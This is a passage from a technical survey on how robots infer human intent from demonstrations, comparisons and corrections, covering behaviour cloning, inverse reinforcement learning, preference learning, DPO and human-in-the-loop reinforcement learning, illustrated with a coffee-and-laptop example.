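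Ross and Bagnell gave the general result in 2010. As *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states it, if the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator with probability ε, then over H steps its expected loss is at most of the order of

min{H, εH²},

where each step is worth at most 1. The square has a simple origin. The chance that the first error falls on any particular step is at most ε, that error can spoil at most H steps, and there are H steps on which it could happen. In the example, εH² is 250. Doubling the length of a task quadruples this figure, until it reaches the limit of H. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) notes that nobody can improve this bound for behaviour cloning in general.

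The bound describes a worst case, and many household tasks tolerate mistakes; an arm that misses a cup can often reach again. But the theoretical worst case is more severe for continuous motion than for discrete choices. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof that errors in continuous control can grow exponentially, and that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent this. The two remedies in its title change the actions or the data instead. With action chunking, the policy predicts a short sequence of actions and executes some or all of them before predicting again. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, for example, predicts 50 steps and executes 15 or 25 of them, so a 500-step run takes 20 to 34 predictions. Exploratory data collection adds variation to the demonstrations, so that they include states slightly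 off the ideal path and the actions that lead back.

Another remedy, DAgger, has the person say what to do in states that the robot itself has reached. According to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, such methods cannot beat behaviour cloning in the worst case, but *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) lists many experiments in which they helped. The experiments are the better guide here because the worst case includes tasks where the robot cannot recover from a mistake.

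A policy cloned from demonstrations does not capture why the person acted as they did. The robot may curve around a laptop because of the laptop, or because of a lamp that stood beside it in every recording. Responding to the lamp is an error called causal confusion.

### Inferring the reward behind the actions

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced, looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrated behaviour. The maximum-entropy version applies the Boltzmann choice model, with β set to 1, to whole trajectories, so a trajectory τ with features Φ(τ) has a probability proportional to exp(θ · Φ(τ)). The likelihood of a set of demonstrations is the product of these probabilities. To find the best-fitting weights, the robot repeatedly moves θ in the direction that raises the log-likelihood, which is

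Σ [Φ(τᵢ) − E(Φ(τ) | θ)],

summed over the demonstrations τᵢ. The second term is the average of the features that the current weights predict. If people stay further from laptops than the robot's current weights predict, the penalty for closeness to laptops increases. The process stops when predicted and demonstrated features match on average.

Unlike a robot that follows a cloned policy, one that plans with a learned reward can make a new plan after drifting off course. But it has to estimate the predicted average again after each change to the reward's weights, which takes a lot of computation for an arm with seven joints.

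Inverse reinforcement learning also has to cope with ambiguity, since many rewards fit the same demonstrations. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons for this when the demonstrator acts perfectly. A reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any demonstration. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. And the same behaviour may be optimal under two quite different rewards. The Boltzmann model deals with the first two, because a constant reward would predict random motion and fixing β also fixes the scale, but it doesn't resolve the third.

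An invented example shows how the third problem arises. Hypothesis A gives closeness to laptops a weight of −3 and path length a weight of −1. Hypothesis B has the same weights and also gives closeness to phones a weight of −3. Both start with a probability of 0.50. If no demonstration takes place near a phone, the phone feature is zero for every possible path, so A and B assign every demonstration the same probability. The robot's belief in B therefore stays at 0.50, even after a thousand detours around laptops.

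Now the person carries coffee across a desk that has a phone on it and no laptop. There are two routes:

| Route | Length | Closeness to phone | Score under A | Score under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| Long | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The probability that the person takes the long route is then

- under A: e⁻² / (e⁻¹ + e⁻²) = 0.27
- under B: e⁻² / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻²) = 0.88

If the person takes the long route, Bayes' rule raises the belief in B from 0.50 to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) = 0.77. A second long-route demonstration would raise it to 0.91. If the person had taken the short route the first time, the belief would have fallen to 0.14. No number of demonstrations would change the belief in a situation where both hypotheses predict the same behavior.

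Ambiguity is sometimes harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a robot doesn't need the exact reward if all the plausible ones lead to the same outcome, as A and B do in a home without phones. The ambiguity matters when the robot first encounters a phone, because its route then depends on whether it kept both hypotheses. If it still gives each a probability of 0.50, the short route has an expected score of −2.5 and the long route −2, so it goes around the phone. If it settled on A because A is simpler, it carries the coffee past the phone. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes a common practice of adding assumptions until only one reward fits. In this example, that would have removed the uncertainty that led the robot to avoid the phone.

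### Labelling flawed demonstrations

Behaviour cloning copies clumsy demonstrations as readily as good ones, so developers usually filter their data. Filtering is laborious and throws away recordings that are useful in other ways. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe an alternative. Their VLA, which Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026, learns from slow, clumsy and failed demonstrations, and also from runs by the company's earlier models. Three kinds of label tell it how each run went:

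- *Speed* is the length of the run, rounded to the nearest 500 steps.
- *Quality* is a score from 1 to 5, given by a human annotator.
- *Mistake* marks any stretch in which the robot went wrong, for example by missing a grasp or doing the wrong subtask.

During training, the prompt includes the labels, so the model learns to predict the actions that go with a particular task at a particular quality and speed. In use, the prompt always specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a run length that only the fastest 15% of recorded runs matched or beat. The developers also remove all the labels from 15% of training examples so that the model learns to act without them. On dexterous tasks, they can then compare its predictions with and without the labels and push the robot's actions further in the direction that the labels shift the predictions.

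Ai and colleagues tested the approach by removing parts of it. A version without labels and a version trained without the autonomous runs both did worse than the full model at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. The gap was clearest in successes per hour.

In a second test, they ranked human demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed, then trained eight models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of them, with and without labels. With labels, performance kept improving as they added data, even though the average quality fell, whereas without labels, adding the poorer data could make the model worse. This is good evidence that the labels matter, since both sets of models were trained on the same recordings, although it covers only one kind of task.

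The labels describe what annotators consider good, which may not be what a particular user wants. For the laundry data, annotators valued neat folding and speed. An annotator who looked only at whether the coffee arrived could give a score of 5 to a robot that carried it over a laptop, and a prompt asking for quality 5 would then encourage that behavior. A score of 3 also doesn't show what was wrong.

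With this much data, even the developers find it hard to say what the demonstrations contain. Physical Intelligence collected no demonstrations of loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, but its model could do the task when a person talked it through the steps. The announcement, *π0.7* (2026), reports that the company later searched the data and found two of its own recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some from a public dataset. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* notes that the public footage shows an arm opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is close to the supposedly new task. It would be even harder to find out whether the data teach a robot to keep drinks away from electronics, because few people would label a recording that way.

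### Learning from video of people

People can demonstrate tasks much faster with their hands than by controlling a robot. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people produced 1,400 demonstrations an hour by hand and 135 by robot. But *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) notes that first-person video of people contains no robot commands, that hands differ from grippers in shape and movement, and that a camera on a person's head has a different view from one on a robot. Software can estimate where the wrist and fingers went, but the video doesn't directly record how hard they squeezed.

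In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tested whether human video could teach a robot something absent from its own data. They fine-tuned π0.5 on robot demonstrations of four tasks, with or without three to five hours of human video per task. Only the video showed the new element of each task. Scores are success rates for the first two tasks and the share of items placed correctly for the other two.

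| Task | New element | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | Unfamiliar kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | Unfamiliar home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The egg task is the most interesting case for intent because the robot could already place eggs in cartons, and the video taught it a rule about where the person wanted them. However, models with little or no prior robot training gained nothing from the video. Kareer and colleagues also had to use robot data alone to teach the model when to open and close the gripper, because they found it too hard to estimate from video how open a hand was.

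Two larger studies disagree about how much more video helps. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models on up to 20,854 hours of video, then fine-tuned them on robot demonstrations of five difficult tasks, such as unscrewing bottle caps. The average completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000, with no sign of levelling off. They also added a training stage with 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data from matching scenes. The resulting model folded shirts with 88% success after one robot demonstration and 100 human ones.

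*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo et al., 2026) found smaller gains from human video than Zheng and colleagues did. It kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours. Success rates in simulation rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for a VLA and from 39.6% to 45.4% for a world-action model, which also predicts future video. Over 240 trials, either difference could be due to chance, though both are increases. The two papers' results conflict less than they appear to, because Zheng and colleagues used over ten times as much video and their pre-training contained no robot data that could have taught the same things.

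Yuan and colleagues also found that more video cut the error in predicting the wrist's position by about 10% to 20%, but did not consistently improve predictions of wrist rotation or finger movement. If this holds generally, video of people carrying coffee should help a robot learn the route around a laptop more than it helps the robot learn to keep the cup level or grip it gently.

In *EgoWAM*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that adding everyday human video to robot demonstrations often made a behaviour-cloned policy worse, because the policy produced human-like motions that the robot couldn't execute. They got better results by also training the policy to predict how the scene would change, since the scene changes in much the same way whether a person or a robot does the task. Across three two-armed tasks, predicting abstract image features improved performance with unfamiliar objects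 and scenes by up to four times. Predicting the movement of points in three dimensions improved performance in familiar conditions by 20% to 30%.

Careful processing can also bridge the gap between human video and robots. *HumanEgo* (2026) erases the person's arm from the video and represents the hand and objects in a form that doesn't depend on the robot. Trained on minutes of video and no robot data, it averaged 92.5% success on four real tasks, 41 percentage points more than policies trained on teleoperation data that took the same time to collect. It needs glasses with accurate hand tracking, assumes that objects don't slip in the hand, and is precise only to about 1 cm.

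Video can also help a robot learn from its own failures. In *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used video to train one model that predicts the result of an action and another that scores how close a situation is to success. When a run fails in a recoverable way, their method samples possible corrections, predicts where each would lead and adds the best to the training data. This raised average success on seven real tasks from 40% to 81% without human intervention. Because the score measures only progress towards completing the task, the method would not correct a robot that delivered the coffee by carrying it over the laptop.

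## Learning intent from comparisons

Someone may be unable to steer a robot smoothly around a laptop with a joystick, but they can still watch recordings of two deliveries and pick the better one. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that people struggle to demonstrate motions for an arm with many joints and to say how much reward a motion should get. Comparing two motions requires neither a demonstration nor a reward value.

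But a person's choice between two runs provides at most one bit of information, while a demonstration records hundreds of actions. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) call learning from comparisons alone very inefficient, and combine comparisons with demonstrations.

### From choices to a reward function

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought comparisons into deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to collect reward. They use the Boltzmann choice model with β set to 1 and only two options, trajectories τ₁ and τ₂:

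P(τ₁ preferred) = exp R(τ₁) / (exp R(τ₁) + exp R(τ₂)).

Dividing the top and bottom by exp R(τ₁) gives

P(τ₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)))) = σ(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)),

where σ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting who will win.

In Christiano and colleagues' version, R is the sum of a neural network's outputs over the steps of a short video clip. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of all the answers:

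loss = − Σ log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected)).

Training adjusts the network to make this loss small. Each answer pushes the two rewards apart in proportion to 1 − σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected)). This factor is about 0.05 if the network already scores the preferred clip 3 points higher, and about 0.95 if it scores that clip 3 points lower. The answers that most contradict the network's current scores therefore have the most influence, even when the person answered wrongly. To limit the effect of wrong answers, Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. They also let people call two clips equally good, which counts as half a vote for each.

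With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning from the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to answer. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour that people can recognise but would find very hard to demonstrate. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their time.

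"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" found that comparisons had to be collected throughout training. When they were collected only at the start, the reward network captured only part of what people wanted, and maximizing its reward led the policy to behave in ways they didn't want. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

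### Choosing which question to ask

Each answer provides little information, so it helps to choose the questions well. Sadigh and colleagues had the robot generate its own pairs of trajectories for people to compare. Their method, volume removal, selects the question expected to eliminate the most candidate reward functions. In simulated driving, they found that it reached the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose or generate their questions.

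Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) identified a flaw in volume removal in *Asking Easy Questions*. The method favours questions whose answer the robot cannot predict, but an answer may be unpredictable because the person can't tell the options apart. For example, a robot learning how fast to move might ask whether someone prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. They proved that two identical trajectories are an optimal question by this measure, and that volume removal works in practice only because the search usually settles on a different question.

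They proposed choosing the question with the largest expected information gain:

information = H(answer) − average of H(answer | θ).

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's reward weights θ, averaged over the possible weights. A good question is therefore one that the robot can't predict but the person can answer confidently. H is entropy, which measures this uncertainty in bits. When there are two possible answers and one has probability p, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

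The laptop-and-phone example from the previous section shows how this works. Hypothesis A penalises closeness to laptops, B penalises closeness to laptops and phones, and each has a probability of 0.50. The robot can show the person a short route that passes a phone and a longer one that avoids it. The probability of choosing the long route is 0.27 under A and 0.88 under B, so the robot's overall prediction is 0.57. The calculation is then

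- robot's uncertainty: H(0.57) = 0.98 bits
- person's uncertainty: ½ H(0.27) + ½ H(0.88) = ½ (0.84 + 0.53) = 0.68 bits
- information: 0.98 − 0.68 = 0.30 bits.

The table compares this with three other questions. The second row replaces the phone with a laptop. The third doubles the short route's closeness to the phone and increases the long route's length from 2 to 4.

| Pair of routes | P(long) under A | P(long) under B | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information |
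|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Laptop, no phone | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Phone, stronger contrast | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Two identical routes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The laptop question is easy for the person to answer but can't distinguish hypothesis A from hypothesis B, since both predict the same answer. The stronger contrast more than doubles the information because the person would answer confidently under either hypothesis. A robot that generates its own questions can ask about a phone even if no demonstration included one.

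Bıyık and colleagues tested the method with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people on a Fetch robot, a wheeled base with one arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which was which, and rated the information-gain questions significantly easier. In the simulations, participants also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık reports a tenfold gain in data efficiency over earlier methods such as volume removal.

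The robot can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking questions. If the calculation includes the drawbacks of asking, such as taking up the person's time, the robot should stop once even the best question isn't informative enough to outweigh them. But if the robot's feature list doesn't include phones, the calculation assigns no value to a question about them, so the robot may stop before the subject comes up.

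### When one verdict covers several judgements

Suppose one delivery takes ten seconds and passes over the laptop, while another takes twenty and goes around it. A person asked which is better has to weigh speed against safety, and their answer doesn't show how they weighed them. They may also weigh the two differently the next day, and the Bradley-Terry model treats that change as noise. As partial remedies, Bıyık describes asking how strongly the person prefers one option and asking whether they want more or less of a named attribute, such as speed.

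Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, go further by letting annotators name the attributes. Their method, FPL, was released in June 2026 and has three steps:

1. **Compare.** An annotator watches two complete runs side by side, names the aspects that matter, such as speed or hygiene, and picks the better run on each. These aspects are called axes.
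2. **Score.** A vision-language model learns to predict a run's score on any axis given in words. Its loss is the Bradley-Terry loss summed over all the axes that annotators used for each pair.
3. **Act.** A policy, in this case π0.5, learns from all the recorded runs with their scores in the prompt, much as π0.7 does with its quality labels. A run of the toast task might have 0.5 for speed and −2.1 for hygiene. In use, the prompt asks for high scores.

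The researchers can then record new runs, collect more comparisons and repeat the process. In the coffee example, the slow delivery would be preferred for safety but not for speed, and neither judgement would affect the other.

Torne and colleagues tested FPL on four tasks with a real Franka arm. They compared it with cloning all the demonstrations, cloning the demonstrations plus successful robot runs (a sparse-reward method), and the same preference-learning process using a single overall verdict. The table shows success rates over 20 trials per method and task.

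| Method | Setting a table | Plating toast | Folding shorts | Cube into chosen bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Cloning plus successful runs | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall verdict, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall verdict, more pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| FPL | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

FPL's average is 38 percentage points above that of the next best method. The fourth method controls for the amount of feedback: it had about as many labels as FPL in most tasks, and where matching the number was impractical, annotators spent more time on it than on FPL. The bowl task somewhat favors FPL, because it tests whether the policy can follow a requested score and there are only three bowls to choose from. Without that task, FPL still leads by 33 points.

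Results on two simulated tasks were more mixed. In the first, the robot had to put two objects into the right containers in the right order without dropping them. FPL succeeded in 84% of runs, compared with 79% for policies trained on the same number of overall verdicts, a difference within the margin of error. In the second, the robot had to place a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but the only fast demonstrations used the left-hand peg. FPL combined speed with the correct peg, succeeding in every run and taking 253 steps on average, compared with about 390 for policies trained on overall verdicts.

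The researchers also tested whether a user could steer a trained policy by asking for different scores. In the bowl task, the FPL policy put the cube in the requested bowl 81% of the time. In simulation, it switched to the left-hand peg on request and succeeded in every run. Policies trained on overall verdicts also switched pegs, with 96% to 97% success, presumably because a request for a low score led them to the "wrong" peg. But these policies were much slower, and a single score could not have distinguished between three bowls.

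Naming axes cut the time per label to a little over half that of an overall verdict, because annotators gave several labels each time they watched a pair of videos. A pair with five labels would still take about 2.7 times as long as a pair with one. The real tasks required 239 to 325 pairs each, which is manageable for a company but a lot for an individual user.

The results are stronger evidence for using several axes than for letting people invent them. According to the paper's appendix, the axes were fixed in advance for three of the four real tasks. Annotators wrote their own only in the toast task, where they produced 41 different labels, many of them synonyms. FPL's large lead in that task is encouraging, but it comes from a single task. The trained policy accepts only a fixed set of axes, so a user who cares about something else has to wait for retraining. Someone must also choose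 which scores to request, since a combination far from anything in the data may not work.

### Turning preferences into behaviour

Christiano and colleagues used online reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts, the reward network scores the result, and the policy changes to score higher, usually over a very large number of attempts. They justified using so many attempts by noting that a program's attempts often cost far less than a person's time, and they needed human feedback on less than 1% of them. Attempts on a physical robot are expensive too, and somebody usually has to put the objects back after each one.

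*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a Franka arm to put a green container in a bowl. Each method needed 160 runs of up to 30 seconds for just five policy updates, and a person marked each run as a success or failure. That is up to 80 minutes of motion per method for one simple task, not counting resets and test runs. Torne and colleagues consider PPO, a common online algorithm, too inefficient for real robots.

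Developers can reduce the number of human labels they need. *CLIFT* (2026) describes a system for tuning Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device model on humanoids, in which people compared only 100 pairs of runs. A vision-language model proposed step-by-step rewards for those runs. The developers used the human choices to select which proposals to keep, then trained a smaller reward model on them. They kept this reward model fixed in later rounds, which requires less labeling but gives up the protection that Christiano and colleagues got from continued feedback.

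Score-conditioned policies such as FPL's avoid trial-and-error optimisation by imitating recorded runs labelled with their scores. A related approach gives highly rated actions more weight during imitation. Lin, Deng and colleagues used it in *How to Peel with a Knife* (2026) to improve how a robot peels vegetables and fruit. One expert rated the thickness of each half-second of peel and the overall quality of each stroke. A small network then learned corrections to the original policy using these ratings. This improved performance by up to 40%, although each comparison used only five trials.

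Weighting worked less well when the data contained several kinds of good and bad behaviour. Torne and colleagues tried it with FPL's own reward model, averaging the scores across axes. It succeeded in 18% of runs on the simulated two-object task, compared with 84% for FPL.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, dispenses with the separate reward model. It starts from the usual goal of earning a high reward r without moving far from a reference policy π_ref. The best policy for that goal satisfies

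r(s, a) = α log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) + a term that depends only on s,

where α sets the penalty for moving away. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model cancels the last term, because both actions start from the same state s. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, for a preferred action a⁺ and a rejected action a⁻:

loss = − log σ(α log(π(a⁺ | s) / π_ref(a⁺ | s)) − α log(π(a⁻ | s) / π_ref(a⁻ | s))).

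Developers can minimise this loss on stored data, so the robot doesn't have to move during training. But the loss depends only on the relative probability of the two actions, so it can fall even when the preferred action becomes less likely. This happens, for example, if training halves the preferred action's probability and divides the rejected action's by 100. The probability they lose goes to other actions, which nobody has judged.

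### Preference tuning of vision-language-action models

This failure can severely degrade a VLA. *FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied plain DPO to a policy for placing cosmetic containers in a holder, and success fell to 13%, or 5% when the objects started in unfamiliar positions. The paper's own method adds one loss term that keeps the probabilities of both actions close to those of the reference policy, and another that trains the policy to imitate the preferred action. With both terms, success was 94%, or 91% from unfamiliar positions. Imitating the preferred actions alone gave 90% and 75%, so learning from the rejected actions as well helped more when the starting positions were unfamiliar.

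The comparisons came from an operator watching the robot. When it was about to fail, the operator rewound the arm to a point before the error, restored the scene using a stored image and demonstrated the right motion. The robot's attempt became the rejected trajectory and the human's the preferred one. After three rounds and 90 to 161 such pairs per task, the policies based on π0.5 had these success rates, averaged over 300 trials per entry:

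| Method | Packing cosmetics | Capping a pen | Inserting a USB plug | Packing a pencil case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 86% | 86% | 82% | 85% |
| Conditioning on a good/bad label | 92% | 94% | 93% | 88% |
| Preferences over whole trajectories | 95% | 93% | 91% | 90% |
| FlowPRO | 99% | 99% | 95% | 93% |

The second and fourth rows give the most direct comparison available between conditioning and a DPO-style loss, since both used the same preference data. The DPO-style loss scored 2 to 7 points higher across these policies and a second set based on π0. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) reports the same ranking with a different base model. A stabilised DPO-style loss therefore seems better for a single fixed goal. Conditioning is better if users will want to trade speed against care after training, which FlowPRO does not allow.

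Matched pairs can be hard to obtain. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that collecting two trajectories under the same conditions is infeasible in the real world. Wu and colleagues' rewinding procedure makes this possible with pens and plugs, but an operator can't reverse damage such as coffee spilled on a laptop. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) avoids resetting the scene by pairing the person's action at the moment they took over with the action the robot's policy would have taken. It learns a Bradley-Terry score from those pairs and uses it to guide the policy during a run, without changing the policy's parameters.

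These systems treat the human's action as preferred because a human performed it, without anyone comparing two videos. They are evaluated mainly on whether the robot completes the task. By contrast, *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for personalised manipulation, reports task success and preference satisfaction separately.

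## Learning from physical corrections and human takeovers

A person who sees a robot arm heading for a laptop can push the arm away immediately, instead of comparing two recordings afterwards. A correction is any human signal that the current behaviour should change, such as a push, an edit or a remark. An intervention is a correction in which the person takes control of the robot. Corrections give the robot evidence about its own mistakes in the situations where they occur, but the reason for a correction is often unclear.

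### Learning reward weights from a push

A compliant robot arm normally gives way to a push and then returns to its planned path, so the person has to push it again on the next delivery. In 2017, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues proposed treating the push as evidence about the person's reward function, an idea that *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) develops further. The robot bends its planned trajectory τ_R in the direction of the push, which gives a corrected trajectory τ_H. It then shifts its reward weights by the difference between the two trajectories' features:

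θ_new = θ_old + α [Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ_R)],

where α sets the size of the step. If the push increases a feature, that feature's weight goes up, and if the push reduces it, the weight goes down. The robot then plans again with the new weights. This is the same update as in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, except that the robot's own plan replaces the average over all the trajectories that the current weights predict. Skipping that average makes the calculation fast enough to run while the arm is moving.

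In an invented example, the robot's reward initially depends only on path length. It plans to carry the coffee 1.0 m in a straight line, with 0.4 m of the path above the laptop and 0.5 m close to the edge of the table. The person pushes the arm sideways, and the corrected path is slightly longer but avoids the laptop. The table shows the weights before and after the push, with α = 2.

| Feature | Planned path | Corrected path | Old weight | New weight, updating all features | New weight, updating one feature |
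|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.0 m | 1.2 m | −1.0 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Distance above laptop | 0.4 m | 0 m | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Distance near table edge | 0.5 m | 0.2 m | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |

If the robot updates every weight, it learns to avoid the laptop, but it also starts avoiding the table edge and puts less weight on path length. On a desk with no laptop, it would now travel 0.3 m further to avoid half a metre of travel near the edge, although nobody asked it to. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* describes the same problem, in which dragging an arm away from a laptop also changes its posture, its path length and its distance from the table edge.

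In 2018, Bajcsy and colleagues found that this unintended learning decreased when the robot changed only the weight of the feature that the push altered most. The last column of the table shows the result. The rule is still a guess about what the person meant. If the same push had taken the arm completely away from the table edge, the edge feature would have changed most, and the robot would have learned nothing about the laptop. A spoken remark can make the meaning clearer, and QuickLAP, covered in the next section, uses language for this purpose.

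### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, released in October 2026, reduces ambiguity about why a person made a correction by having them change the scene instead of the robot's motion. The robot repeats the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. If the person slides a laptop out from under the arm's path, the path's length, the arm's posture and its distance from the table edge all stay the same, so only the laptop can explain the edit.

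The method, FERRET, extends the feature traces described earlier by letting the person move an object instead of the arm. The researchers record both kinds of trace in extended reality, using a virtual robot that can't damage anything. One version of the network receives the gripper's position relative to each object, so moving the laptop 20 cm to the left gives it the same input as moving the gripper 20 cm to the right.

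The method was tested on a scene with a laptop beside a cup that the robot didn't need to avoid. When trained on traces of the robot's motion, every network learned to avoid the area where both objects had stood. When trained on traces in which the laptop moved away, the network using relative positions learned a feature close to the correct one. Two other networks, which inferred the relations between objects, marked too wide an area as undesirable, but they were better at learning that the laptop matters only when the robot carries an open cup.

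The researchers produced all the traces themselves, so the results don't show whether other people would find it natural to edit scenes or would choose informative edits. Edits also can't express preferences about the motion itself, such as its speed. A push works better for those.

### Inferring a goal from partial steering

In shared control, the person steers and the robot combines their input with its own actions. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, traces the term to work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s. The systems developed there observed an operator's inputs, inferred the desired task and helped carry it out.

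Suppose a person uses a joystick to guide an arm towards either a mug or a glass, and the robot initially considers the two equally likely. If the first joystick movement is three times as likely from someone who wants the mug, Bayes' rule raises the mug's probability to 75%. One way to help is to blend the two sets of commands,

a = (1 − w) a_human + w a_robot,

and increase w as the robot becomes more certain of the goal. The person can then steer roughly while the robot handles the precise approach. This is particularly useful in assistive robotics, the most common application in the survey.

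The robot can also pull the arm towards the wrong object if the person's real goal isn't among the options. Of the 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed, 22 used intent or goal inference. User testing across the field was limited, with fewer than two participants in 41 papers and a median of 10 in the rest.

### From DAgger to human takeovers

Pushes can change an explicit reward directly, but an end-to-end policy such as a VLA has no reward weights to adjust. Developers therefore usually turn corrections into training data. DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, does this in a loop:

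1. Train a policy on human demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask a person for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat.

The policy's own mistakes lead it into certain states, and the person supplies the right action in them. This addresses compounding error, because the new data show how to recover from states that the original demonstrations may not include.

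The third step is difficult with a physical robot because the person has to specify precise motions for an arm they aren't controlling, without seeing what their commands would do. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *BEE* that DAgger also assumes someone is always available to answer. In human-gated DAgger, or HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when they think it is performing badly. The robot then learns to imitate what they did.

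Taking over is much easier than labelling individual actions, and it concentrates human effort where the policy is weak. However, HG-DAgger does not treat the robot's actions before the takeover as bad examples, even though the person intervened because they disliked what the robot was doing. It also copies any hesitation or poor technique in the person's actions.

### Reinforcement learning with interventions

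*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that uses human takeovers to guide reinforcement learning. First, an operator collects 200 examples of a completed task and 1,000 of an incomplete one, which takes about five minutes. The developers use these examples to train an image classifier to recognise success. The robot receives a reward only when the classifier detects completion, though some tasks also include a small penalty for using the gripper.

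The operator then provides 20 to 30 demonstrations and supervises the robot as it practises, taking over with a 3D mouse when necessary. The system stores the demonstrations in one dataset and the robot's experience in another, and adds the interventions to both. Each training update draws equally from the two datasets, so the human actions still strongly influence training as the robot collects more of its own experience.

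A network Q(s, a) learns to estimate the future reward from taking action a in state s. Its basic training target is

r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the policy's next action and γ is a discount that makes earlier success worth more. The policy learns to choose actions with high estimates. Human actions provide useful experience, but the policy doesn't have to copy them and can replace them with better ones.

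HIL-SERL had a 100% success rate on a range of tasks that included installing computer memory and assembling an IKEA shelf. Policies that imitated the same amount of human data averaged 49.7%. HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6. Most tasks needed one to two and a half hours of training, although fitting a timing belt took six. Each policy learned only one narrow task, though, and the reward measured only whether the robot completed it.

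Interventions can also distort the value estimates. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly giving long interventions that finish the task, especially early in training, because the network then overestimates future reward. Suppose the arm drifts over the laptop, and a person always takes over and completes the delivery 50 steps later. With γ = 0.99, a completion reward of 1 has a discounted value of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, at the moment of the drift. If the network learns to associate the drift with that reward, it will assign the mistake a high value even though the robot could not have recovered alone.

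*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is one of several later methods that try to make better use of interventions. It uses successful human experience to estimate how much reward good actions should lead to, then trains the robot to rate its actions just before a takeover below those human-derived reference actions. It also defines a "fence" around actions similar to those that people have taken. The policy can look for improvements inside the fence without any penalty for differing from the human, but the system pushes it back towards human behaviour when it goes outside.

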